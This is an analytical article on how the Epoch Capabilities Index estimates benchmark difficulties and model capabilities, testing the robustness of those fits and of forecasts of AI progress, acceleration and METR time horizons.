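An uneven spread of question difficulty can affect how models rank. Sun and colleagues removed questions from each of eight mathematics benchmarks to make the remaining difficulties more even. The average rank correlation between models' results on one benchmark and their results on the other seven rose from 0.89 to 0.93. Removing the same number of questions at random left it at about 0.90. The improvement is modest and based on only 12 models.

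The gaps can also keep a benchmark from detecting progress. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only within a range of difficulty no wider than the benchmark's largest gap, the improvement may fall entirely between two questions, where no number of repeated tests can detect it. If the range is wider than the largest gap, it must contain at least one question, and enough repetitions will reveal the improvement.

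This result describes the worst case, in which a language model can improve at one level of difficulty and nowhere else. Rasch's model, which produced the difficulty estimates, instead assumes that a more capable language model has a better chance on every question. Real progress probably falls between these two cases.

When all 12 models fail a question, its estimated difficulty depends largely on the prior. Sun and colleagues found that leaving out any one model changed the estimates little, but this doesn't show how the estimates would change if a much stronger model were added.

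One way to fill gaps in a benchmark is to have a language model rewrite existing questions, then test the original 12 models on the new versions. Adding three questions to a benchmark this way reduced the combined size of its three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. The method works within the range that the models can measure, but it can't reliably place a question that none of them can solve.

Suppose half the questions on a new benchmark have a difficulty of about 172 and the other half 230, all with a slope of 0.147. Models at 150 and 155 would score 4% and 8% on the easier half and almost nothing on the harder half, so their overall scores would be 2% and 4%, as in the first example. But as models improved, their scores would stall near 50% until they could answer the harder questions. The table compares the single logistic curve through the two low scores with the scores models would actually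 get.

| Capability | Single logistic curve | Two groups of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2% | 2% |
| 155 | 4% | 4% |
| 160 | 8% | 8% |
| 170 | 26% | 22% |
| 180 | 60% | 39% |
| 190 | 86% | 47% |
| 200 | 96% | 50% |
| 210 | 99% | 52% |
| 230 | 100% | 75% |

Up to a capability of 160, the two columns match to the nearest percentage point. The real score then climbs more slowly and almost stops near 50%, because the models have solved most of the easier questions and can't yet solve the harder ones. It rises by only five percentage points between capabilities of 190 and 210, although that gap in capability is as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

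The real score reaches 50% at about 201, while the single curve predicted 177. The fit therefore underestimates the difficulty here, whereas Ho and colleagues expect it to overestimate. The 50% point lies halfway between the difficulties of the two groups, so making the harder group another 20 points harder would raise it by 10. Today's scores would barely change, because they come almost entirely from the easier half.

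Real benchmarks rarely divide so neatly, and a smooth spread of difficulties would produce a gentler curve. But the early scores on any hard benchmark come mainly from its easiest questions. Knowing which questions the models solved can show, for example, that all the successes belong to one type of problem, but it doesn't show how much more capable a model must be to solve the rest.

### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

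The distances in these examples also assume that a point of capability means the same thing everywhere on the scale, which the scores alone can't establish. Suppose someone relabels every capability C as e^(C/50) and adjusts all the curves to match, so that every predicted score stays the same. Three models released a year apart, with capabilities of 130, 140 and 150, would be at 13.5, 16.4 and 20.1 on the new scale. Progress is steady on the original scale, but on the new one the second year's gain is 22% larger than the first's.

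Both scales fit the scores equally well. The ECI uses the first because its makers chose a logistic curve for every benchmark. That choice has some empirical support, since a single scale has to make many benchmarks' curves roughly logistic at once. But the clipped line fits about as well and would space the models somewhat differently.

Epoch AI agrees that ECI values are "meaningless by themselves" but maintains that comparisons between models are meaningful. Similarly, it argues that the slope of a trend has no absolute meaning but that a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. It also relates the index to METR's time horizon, which roughly doubled with each five-point gain when the ECI launched. By that rule, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 represent about four doublings, or a 16-fold increase in time horizon.

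The reply holds for the order of the models, which stays the same under any relabelling of the scale that keeps more capable models higher. The claim about trends needs more support, because changing the scale's spacing can make steady progress look like acceleration. An outside measure such as the time horizon can support the spacing, but only over the range where both measures exist. The claim that an unsolved benchmark lies 22 points beyond the best model has much weaker support, because it depends on both the spacing and a part of the benchmark's curve that no model has reached.

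## Do the difficulties hold when the data or assumptions change?

The usual way to test a fitted difficulty is to change the data or the assumptions, refit, and compare the difficulties. Published refits often compare the speed of progress or the ranking of models instead. Those results can stay the same even when difficulties change, because a trend draws on dozens of models and a model's capability draws on several benchmarks, while each difficulty concerns only one benchmark.

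### Changing the benchmarks, the anchor or the period

Ho and colleagues ran six checks on their fit. One unit on their scale equals about 24 ECI points.

| What they changed | Result | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of benchmarks per model | Similar values, with more outliers under a looser rule | Capabilities |
| Benchmark that anchors the scale | Very small changes | Capabilities and difficulties |
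| Benchmarks included (100 random selections) | Median progress of 0.54 units a year, with a 95% range of 0.43 to 0.64 | Trend |
| Period covered (data from before 2023 added) | Progress of 0.42 units a year instead of 0.55 | Trend |
| Curve (clipped line instead of logistic) | Similar accuracy on hidden scores | Predicted scores |
| Type of benchmark (reported by developers or not) | Capabilities 0.12 units higher on reported benchmarks | Capabilities |

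The random selections show that the estimated speed of progress, about 13 ECI points a year, doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. For each selection, Ho and colleagues recorded the trend and the total range of capabilities, but not how much each benchmark's difficulty changed.

In the check with older data, adding about 100 scores from before 2023 cut the trend by almost a quarter. But GPT-5's fitted capability moved only from 2.65 to 2.61, o3's from 2.51 to 2.48 and GPT-4's from 1.60 to 1.62, all shifts of one ECI point or less. Since the trend can change this much while capabilities barely change, a steady trend is weak evidence that difficulties are steady.

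Ho and colleagues checked the difficulties only by changing the anchor, which is a weak test. A new anchor moves the zero point and changes the size of the unit, but apart from the effect of the small penalty on large values, it leaves the relative distances between benchmarks unchanged. The difficulties would therefore have passed this check even if some of those distances were badly wrong.

The check with the clipped line compared only the accuracy of predicted scores. Comparing the difficulties too could have been more revealing, because difficulties on hard benchmarks depend heavily on the assumed curve. The two sets of difficulties would need converting first, because in the clipped formula a model scores 0% when its capability equals D and 50% only when its capability reaches D + 1/(2α).

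Simulated data can also be used to test the difficulties, because the true values are known. Ho and colleagues simulated models and 30 benchmarks, but they used the results to measure how quickly their method detects a sudden acceleration in progress. Detection usually took two to three months, and the method falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. They kept only simulated scores between 5% and 95%, which excluded the very low scores that cause the most trouble when estimating difficulties.

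The error bars on the difficulties are widest for the hardest benchmarks, but they don't show how much a difficulty would change if the table included different models.

Two fits may not be directly comparable if most of their benchmarks differ. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code for internal use and applied it to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of which are Anthropic's own. Few scores connect these private benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's values are not directly comparable with the public index.

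Even repeated runs on the same data can disagree, as those of the four-ability fit did.

### How the fit treats scores of 0% and 100%

In a post on 17 November 2026, Tim H reported that the Bayesian ECI is sensitive to its upper limit on scores, which lowers a perfect score to 99.9%. No reply from Epoch AI appears under the post.

An apparently trivial choice can matter because the fit uses a beta distribution, in which the evidence that a score y provides about the expected score depends on its log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)). Raising y from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but raises the log-odds from 4.6 to 6.9.

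Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 0.1 and a noise level of 0.1, and a model gets a perfect score. The table shows how far the model's estimated capability would be above the benchmark's difficulty if this score were the only evidence.

| Value entered for a perfect score | Best-fitting distance above the difficulty |
|---|---|
| 99% | 36 ECI points |
| 99.9% | 44 ECI points |
| 99.99% | 49 ECI points |

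The test result is the same in all three rows. The effect is smaller in a real fit, because the model's other scores also help determine its position on the scale and the benchmark's slope and noise level can adjust.

A perfect score on a very easy test may also slightly lower a leading model's estimated capability, or raise the test's estimated difficulty. The score means only that the model is above the benchmark's range, but the fit treats it as an exact measurement of 99.9%. With the same slope and noise, the formula makes a recorded 99.9% about eight times less likely for a model 74 points above the benchmark's difficulty than for one 44 points above it.

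The formula is symmetrical, so the same problem arises at the bottom of the scale. Epoch AI enters a score of zero as 0.1%, and that score alone would put the benchmark 44 points above the model. A lower limit of 1% would make the gap 36 points, and one of 0.01% would make it 49. If many models score zero on a new benchmark, its difficulty therefore depends partly on the lower limit, which was chosen for computational convenience.

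Epoch AI requires four mid-range scores per model, which partly protects the capability estimates but doesn't guarantee that a benchmark has any scores in that range. A formula based on the number of questions solved would not need a limit, because any weak model could solve none of 48 questions.

### FrontierMath before and after models began to solve it

A benchmark's difficulty drifts if it changes as stronger models enter the table. The best test for drift is a benchmark that models mostly failed in 2025 but could do much better on in 2026. Direct comparisons are hard because Epoch AI planned to publish difficulties but did not display them when it launched the index. Its early table of scores still allows a rough reconstruction of one benchmark's difficulty at the time.

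Epoch AI's table has 48 results on the first three tiers of FrontierMath. The highest are GPT-5's, at 25% on its medium setting and 27% on high, so no model in the table had come close to 50%. A logistic curve fitted to all 48 results by least squares has a slope of about 0.16 and reaches 50% at an index score of about 156, six points above GPT-5's.

Scores from individual models give conflicting estimates of the benchmark's difficulty. Assuming the same slope, GPT-5 mini, with an index of 142 and a score of 19%, would put the difficulty at 151. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher index, 146, but scored 10%, which would put it at 160.

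Epoch AI later corrected for faulty problems by treating 57% as the maximum score. Fitting the curve to the corrected scores lowers the estimated difficulty from about 156 to 151, even though the models' answers haven't changed. Part of the drop occurs because 50% now means half of the sound problems rather than half of all problems. On the corrected curve, a raw score of 50% would require a capability of about 162.

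Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, allows a rough comparison over time. Grok 4, with an index of 145.9 in the early table, had solved one of the 48 problems. If the slope was between WeirdML's 0.08 and ARC-AGI's 0.21, that result implies a difficulty between 164 and 194.

*A benchmark is a sensor*, which uses Epoch AI's public code and includes newer models, estimates Tier 4's difficulty at 161.6, about 12 points above GPT-5. Estimating it no longer requires a long extrapolation, because it falls within the range of existing models. Lee gives GPT-5.6 Sol an index of 162, and Bogaart and colleagues give Claude Fable 5.2 an index of 174.

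The newer estimate is just below the range implied by Grok 4's result, which fits Ho and colleagues' suspicion that early estimates were too high. But this is weak evidence, because the bottom of the range would have been 161 if Grok 4 had solved one more problem. Any change in difficulty may also partly reflect the June 2026 corrections to Tier 4.

*A benchmark is a sensor* gives the figure of 161.6 a margin of 0.75 points. This margin is the uncertainty about the capability of a model that scores 50%, assuming that the curve is right. It gives little indication of how far the curve might move in another refit, and the post advises taking the specific curves "with a huge grain of salt".

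The positions of o3 and other models have also moved. Between Epoch AI's early table and a later one with the same anchors, o1 rose from 140.7 to 142.7, while o1-mini stayed just below 137. The gap between o1-mini and o3 grew from about 7 points to 10. The estimated difficulty of a benchmark placed mainly by its o1 and o3 results would have risen by two or three points too.

### Splitting the models at random

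Question-level data make larger tests possible, because thousands of models have answered the same questions. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) fitted a difficulty and a slope to each of MMLU's 14,042 questions, using answers from 1,000 open models. They then randomly split the models into two groups of 500 and estimated the difficulties separately for each group. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.992.

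This tests the difficulties directly. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.992, and the difficulties had a standard deviation of 2.24, so a question's two estimates typically differed by only about 0.3. With 500 models per group, the estimates hardly depend on which models happened to be chosen.

Randomly splitting the models gives two halves with nearly the same mix. Suppose models from one family have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly at an ability of 0, while models from another need an ability of 2. If each half contains equal numbers from both families, both halves will give a difficulty near 1. A new table containing only the second family would give a difficulty of 2. Random splitting therefore measures the error from having a limited number of models but can't detect the error from having the wrong kinds of models.

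Many of the models in this study were also closely related. Paquin and Jain found that the 1,000 entries came from 869 distinct checkpoints and only 50 combinations of base family and size. They consider this harmless for estimating difficulties, but it matters for judging stability, because closely related models will have ended up in both halves and made the halves more alike.

Agreement between halves doesn't remove the problem of extrapolation either. The hardest question had a fitted difficulty of 7.12, while the most capable model had an ability of 3.14. Two groups of similar models can yield similar difficulties for such a question because both fits extend the same curve in the same way.

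When some questions suit some models better than others, the estimated difficulties depend on which models were tested. The usual formulas don't allow for this because they give each model a single ability. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* uses a formula that places models and questions on a map and lowers a model's chance of answering correctly when the question is far from it. A question can then look hard because most of the tested models are far from it, and look easier when closer models are added.

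A better test would compare difficulties fitted on older models with those fitted on newer ones. Kordi and colleagues ran a similar check on the newer Qwen3 models, whose accuracy fell steadily as the fitted difficulty rose.

This shows that the difficulties carried over to a new family to some extent, but the check is coarse. It compared average accuracy on tenths of each dataset, and a tenth of MMLU-Pro, for example, is about 1,200 questions. Even if the fitted difficulties had a correlation of only 0.5 with the questions' difficulties for Qwen3, average accuracy over groups this large would very probably still fall steadily as fitted difficulty rose. The result supports ranking large groups of questions by difficulty, but it is much weaker evidence for the order of any two questions.

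### The same questions in other languages

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, kept the models the same, estimated question difficulties separately for each language, and compared them. They used answers from 102 models to 250 grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and from 103 models to a translated selection of MMLU questions in seven languages.

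When the formula included both difficulty and slope, the average correlation between two languages was 0.48 for the mathematics problems and 0.47 for MMLU. The simpler Rasch model, which has no slopes, gave 0.50 and 0.52. Correlations were higher between similar languages. Under the Rasch model, the correlation on the mathematics problems was 0.72 between German and Russian but 0.19 between French and Telugu.

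Dhar and colleagues also split the models into halves within each language, and the estimates from the two halves agreed strongly. Noise from having only about 100 models therefore doesn't explain these low figures. A random split alone would not have revealed how much the estimates change between languages.

Slopes were even less stable, with an average correlation of about 0.10 between languages. In the fit with slopes, the standard deviation of a mathematics problem's rank across languages was about 50 places for difficulty and 67 for slope, where random ranks would give roughly 70. The instability of the slopes matters for extrapolation, which relies on them.

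Model rankings held up much better. Dhar and colleagues used the Rasch model to select half of the mathematics problems, and that half ranked held-out models almost exactly as the full set did, with a median correlation of 0.97. Some agreement is automatic, because the full set includes the selected half. On MMLU, selecting questions by difficulty, slope and guessing together reduced the median correlation to 0.69. Model rankings can therefore be stable even when difficulties are not, but they can suffer if they rely on unstable slopes.

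Translation can make a question's wording clearer or more confusing, and models know some languages better than others. To separate these effects, Dhar and colleagues aligned each language's scale with the English one, using the most stable quarter of the questions. They traced the instability to particular questions that became easier or harder in translation, beyond any general difference between the languages.

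This finding conflicts with an assumption in *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of what models know about local cultures. The study gives each question the same difficulty in every language and attributes any difference in results to the model's ability in that language. The assumption is convenient because the difficulty then cancels out when comparing the same model's log-odds in two languages. If translation makes a question harder in one language, the difficulty no longer cancels, and the fit can underestimate the model's ability in that language.

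The instability of single questions doesn't carry over fully to whole benchmarks. If 250 questions shift independently, some getting easier and others harder, their average shifts only about one sixteenth as much as a typical question. Averaging doesn't reduce a shift that moves all the questions in the same direction.

### Model families and training on test-like tasks

Training on tasks similar to those in a benchmark is one such cause. Epoch AI's early table includes scores on GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics benchmark, for several families of open models. For each family, we can interpolate on the log-odds scale between the models just below and just above 50% to find the index value at which the score would be 50%.

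| Family | Release | Index value at 50% on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | 110 |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 109 |
| Qwen | Late 2023 | 106 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | September 2024 | 94 |

The first two families, both from Meta, reach 50% within about a point of each other. Qwen2.5-Coder reaches 50% about 15 points lower, which is three quarters of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Low scores can't explain the gap, because all the families have scores near the middle of the curve.

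The 94 is the least certain of these values, because the nearest Qwen2.5-Coder models are almost 20 points apart. But the difference is visible without interpolation in three models with an index between 104 and 106. Falcon-40B scored 25% on GSM8K, Llama 2 13B scored 34%, and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B scored 66%.

Training the newer models on many problems like those in GSM8K would explain this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that this happened. Qwen2.5-Coder specialises in programming, and its skills may suit mathematics better than they suit the other benchmarks in the index. Developers also reported many of the older scores themselves and may have used different prompts. Whatever the cause, no single difficulty for GSM8K suits all four families, so its fitted value is a compromise that depends on how many models of each kind are in the table.

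An invented example shows how training can distort the curve. A benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. An older model with a capability of 140 scores 27%. A newer model at 150 should score 50%, but it was trained on similar tasks. That training adds five points to its capability on this benchmark alone, so it scores 62%. A logistic curve through the two scores has a slope of 0.15 and a difficulty of 147. The benchmark therefore looks easier than it was for the older model, and its scores seem to rise faster with capability than they do.

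Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than developers of proprietary models. If so, the index may understate the gap between open and proprietary models. The estimated difficulties would also depend on the mix of open and proprietary models in the data, especially for benchmarks that developers like to publicise.

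Ho and colleagues looked for such effects by comparing two groups of benchmarks. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight major developers had publicly reported a score on it. To make the groups similar in difficulty, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, which left nine optimized-for benchmarks and ten others. They estimated the models' capabilities separately from each group and repeated the comparison with different anchor benchmarks.

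Capabilities were on average 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. That is about 3 ECI points, or two and a half months of progress at the usual rate. To see whether chance could explain the difference, Ho and colleagues divided the benchmarks at random, 100 times for each anchor. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so random divisions often produced differences of this size.

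With so few benchmarks, the test could reliably detect only a large effect, so the result is not evidence that the effect is absent. An average difference of 0.12 and an average p-value of 0.22 imply that random divisions produced differences with a standard deviation of roughly 0.10 to 0.16, depending on whether the p-values were one-sided or two-sided. The test would have an 80% chance of reaching the usual 5% threshold only if the true difference were about 0.27 to 0.39 units, which is 7 to 9 ECI points, or six to eight months of progress. If the true difference were 0.12, the test would detect it only about one time in five.

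The two groups are also imperfect stand-ins for what developers trained on. A developer may report a benchmark without having prepared for it, or prepare for one and never report it. Averaging over all models could hide heavy optimisation by a few developers.

A larger test of the same design would still miss drift that affects all the reported benchmarks equally. Suppose training on similar tasks raises every model's performance on those benchmarks by the equivalent of five ECI points. The fit can match the higher scores by lowering the benchmarks' difficulties by five points and leaving the capabilities unchanged. Ho and colleagues compared only capabilities, so they would have found no difference, even though the reported benchmarks had become five points easier relative to the unreported ones.

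## Forecasts checked against later models

Refits show whether an estimate is stable. Forecasts are a harder test, because nobody can adjust a prediction to fit scores that don't exist yet. A capability index can support forecasts of how capable future models will be and how they will score on benchmarks that today's models partly solve or almost entirely fail.

Forecasting capability only requires extending a trend, but forecasting a benchmark score also requires the benchmark's difficulty and slope. Suppose the best model's ECI score rises by 14 points in a year, which is about the recent pace. If the best model today scores 40% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the logistic formula predicts that the best model a year later will score 73%. A gain of 11 or 16 points would change the prediction only to 67% or 77%.

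If the model scores 2%, the benchmark's slope is not well known, so the prediction is much less certain. After the same 14-point gain, the formula predicts 6% with WeirdML's slope of 0.08 and 28% with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21. Most published tests concern capability, so they don't address this problem.

### The capability trend against the record

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the models that were the most capable when released. The line rises by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points a year (11 to 16). With the pre-2023 data included, it rises by about 10 ECI points a year.

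The line reaches about 4.4 units when extended to October 2028, or an ECI of roughly 192. Ho and colleagues call this forecast naive because it leaves out the causes of progress. Slower growth in training compute could lower the trend, and AI systems that help with AI research could raise it.

Ho and colleagues also tested the method on past data by extending the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024. The forecast was slightly too low for the following year. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, that same month, and every later record-setting model in the data was a reasoning model. They chose the date because this change made it an unfavourable starting point for the method.

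Epoch AI's more recent scores suggest that the error could easily have been large. Five models set records between March 2023 and June 2024, from GPT-4 at 126.2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. A straight line through them rises by 2.3 points a year and predicts 131 for August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, scored 150. Starting the line one model earlier, with LLaMA-65B, which Meta released just 18 days before GPT-4, raises the slope to 9.3 points a year and the prediction to 140. The scores come from a 2026 refit, so a forecaster in 2024 would have had somewhat different numbers, but a trend through so few models depends heavily on where it starts.

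The 0.55-unit trend has also been reasonably accurate since Ho and colleagues published it, though again too low. Starting from GPT-5, it predicts a record of about 166 or 167 for early November 2026, and the ends of the 95% interval give about 163 and 170. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November and scored 174, about seven months ahead of the central prediction.

That range allows only for uncertainty about the slope. A later projection by Epoch AI also accounts for the scatter of individual models around the trend. It used data from 1 September 2026 and fitted separate lines to reasoning models, which gained 14 points a year, and other models, which gained 6. For 12 November, the line for reasoning models predicts 168.0, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1.

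Claude Fable 5.2, with an index of 174, was at the very top of the interval. It is 6 points above the line, whereas the 13 models used to fit the line are all within about 2 points of it. The line would not reach 174 until April 2027. Bogaart and colleagues gave the previous record holder, GPT-6 Astra, an index of 169, which was well inside the interval.

The line and the new score come from different methods, because Epoch AI introduced Barry's Bayesian version on 4 November. Bogaart and colleagues report that the change moved models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, but some models may have moved further. Lee's earlier figure for GPT-6 Astra was 166, three points below its November score. A shift of that size would explain half of Fable 5.2's lead over the line. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable 5.2's score is "just one data point".

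Even an accurate forecast of the index would not show what a model can do at work. Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including the two highest on the index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

### Could the index detect a change of pace?

A straight-line forecast fails if progress speeds up or slows down, so Ho and colleagues also designed a method to detect acceleration. The method fits two connected straight lines to the record-setting models, with the bend at the date that gives the best fit. If the second line is steeper than the first by more than a set factor, the change counts as an acceleration.

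In simulations, the detector usually needed two to three months to detect a change. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The detector was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. Larger accelerations were only slightly easier to detect.

The false-alarm rate averaged 38% but ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the period. If a forecaster thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the pace of progress has recently doubled, an alarm would raise that chance only to 47%, even if the detector never missed a real doubling. Ho and colleagues recommend using the detector as a prompt for further investigation.

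On real data, the best-fitting bend was in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year (about 8 to 16 ECI points a year). This 1.95-fold increase was just below the twofold threshold Ho and colleagues had set.

Epoch AI found much the same in a separate analysis of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Its best-fitting line bends on 8 April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Only 17 models set records in this period. When Epoch AI resampled them, a bent line fit better than a straight one in 90% of the samples on AIC and about 80% on BIC, the stricter criterion.

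The date of the supposed bend looks odd because the first reasoning models came out five months later. The fit requires its two lines to connect, which may explain the early date. In Epoch AI's September 2026 chart, the line for reasoning models starts about 5 points above the line for other models and then rises faster. Extended backwards, the steeper line meets the other in February 2024. Connected lines can't show a sudden jump, so the fit may place the bend months before the jump happened.

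Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earliest data, predicted the later data, then added one more observation and repeated this. It judged the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each fit.

Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the test couldn't establish a precise growth rate. The separate lines also relied on hindsight, because there were no reasoning models to fit in August 2024.

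The fourth measure, an index built from WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best.

### Is the speed-up an artefact of the benchmarks?

In 2026, one critic argued that the 2024 speed-up may partly come from the choice of benchmarks. Designers try to build tests that separate current models. From 2024 onwards, they produced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills reasoning models are best at. The critic calculated that the fitted slopes of these newer benchmarks are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty on large values.

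Steeper slopes alone need not distort the index, because the formula gives each benchmark its own slope. New benchmarks do distort it if they change what it measures. Suppose models improve at constant rates, by 6 points a year in general knowledge and 18 in multi-step reasoning. An index that gives reasoning one sixth of the weight rises by 8 points a year. If new benchmarks increase that weight to five sixths, the index rises by 16 points a year, twice as fast, even though the models are improving at the same rates as before.

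With the same two rates, increasing the weight of reasoning in the benchmarks from one half to three quarters would raise the pace only from 12 to 15 points a year. The artefact could plausibly account for part of the speed-up, but accounting for all of it would require a very large shift in weights or very different rates of improvement.

Agreement with METR's time horizon is less reassuring than it seems. Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in that measure in October 2024. The critic replies that METR also combines different kinds of test, with very short software actions at the easy end and longer tasks above them. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress will appear to accelerate when models move from the short tasks to the longer ones. The trend in METR's data does steepen near that transition.

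WeirdML fits the critic's explanation because it is a single benchmark, with no such change in what it measures. Another explanation, from Epoch AI, is that developers have not focused their recent training on conditions like WeirdML's, which allow a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

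The two sides disagree less than it seems. Epoch AI acknowledges that the three measures that show acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics. These subjects suit reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for correct answers, because developers can check the answers automatically. The acceleration could be real in these subjects and much weaker elsewhere.

The critic and a commenter suggested several refits that could help to settle the question:

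- Replace the logistic curve with other curves.
- Score each model only on benchmarks that existed before its release.
- Let a benchmark's slope differ between models released before it and models released after it.
- Use only benchmarks with similar slopes, or only those whose scores span the 2024 bend.
- Rate how much multi-step reasoning each benchmark requires, and keep the mix constant over time.

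The critic expects the speed-up to survive a change of curve and to shrink only a little with older benchmarks, so those results would not change the critic's mind. If the speed-up vanished under a new curve, that would be strong evidence that it is an artefact. Keeping the mix constant may also be wrong, because an index should give reasoning more weight at the top of the scale if the most important tasks really do require more reasoning as they get harder. None of the studies discussed here reports the results of these refits.

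### From capability to time horizons

Ho and colleagues' formula for converting capability into METR's time horizon, here the length of task that a model completes half the time, is

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58),

where C is capability on the paper's scale. Each gain of 0.19 units, or about 4.5 ECI points, doubles the predicted horizon. This is close to the rule of five points per doubling that Epoch AI gave when it launched the index. At 0.55 units a year, the horizon doubles about every four months.

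The formula's R² of 0.85 is uncertain because it was measured on only about ten models, 40% of the roughly 26 that METR and the index had in common. Ho and colleagues chose those ten at random, so they came from the same period as the rest. The test shows that the formula can fill gaps between known models, but it provides little evidence of how well the formula predicts future ones.

As a small additional check, the table compares the formula's predictions for models released since then with METR's measurements. The predictions for the last two models use their ECI values, converted to the paper's scale.

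| Model | Predicted time horizon (minutes) | METR's measurement (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 8 | 19 |
| o1 | 46 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 43 | 86 |
| o3 | 108 | 91 |
| GPT-5 | 181 | 137 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 180 | 289 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 390 | 719 |

The predictions were too low for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but also for the earlier Claude models. All four Claude models in the table have horizons 1.6 to 2.3 times as long as predicted, while those of o1, o3 and GPT-5 are slightly shorter than predicted. This pattern is to be expected, because METR's tasks mostly involve software, a particular strength of Claude models. METR also ran the three OpenAI models at their medium settings, while the capabilities in the formula come from high settings. The relationship seems to have held into early 2026, with an error of about a factor of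 two that depends partly on the developer.

Predictions for the newest models are less certain. For an ECI of 174, the formula gives a horizon of about 124 hours, or three 40-hour working weeks. Starting from GPT-5's measured horizon and doubling it every five points gives about 64 hours. Both calculations are reasonable, but they differ by about a factor of two, and the strengths of individual models add further uncertainty.

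Long horizons are also hard to measure. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 already ran from 109 to 1,225 minutes. In METR's November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". If measured horizons become less precise, they can no longer strictly test the formula.

This uncertainty also affects the long-range forecast. For October 2028, Ho and colleagues predict a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. In their formula, an error of 0.2 capability units, or about 5 ECI points, doubles or halves the predicted horizon.

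### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic uses its own version of the index to watch for acceleration in its models. It began including the results in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, with Claude Mythos Preview, according to the post *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. The cards only plot the values, so the post's author read them off the image.

Anthropic's method resembles Ho and colleagues' detector. Anthropic fits two straight lines to its index over time and compares their slopes, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card. A slope ratio of 2 would mean that the pace had doubled.

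In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic described a line through its eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rises by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only 1.0 point above the line, within the usual error.

Only models that set a record affect the slope ratio, so Opus 4.7, which was weaker than Mythos Preview, did not change it. This rule suits a measure of the best available capability, but it makes the ratio slow to reflect disappointing releases, even though one strong model can raise it at once.

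With so few models, the ratio also depends on where the second line starts. At 13.6 points a year, Anthropic's expected gain over six months is 6.8 points. If the second line starts six months before a model that is 5.8 points above the trend, the actual gain is 12.6 points and the ratio is 1.9. If it starts a year before that model, the actual gain is 19.4 points, the expected gain is 13.6, and the ratio is 1.4.

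The choice of benchmarks may also matter. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates placed Mythos Preview on the existing trend of Epoch AI's public index. A jump on Anthropic's index, which relies mostly on private benchmarks, may not be matched on other indices.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the internal index for a longer comparison. A small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

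Other reasonable analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4 times. METR suggested that this drop might have occurred because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

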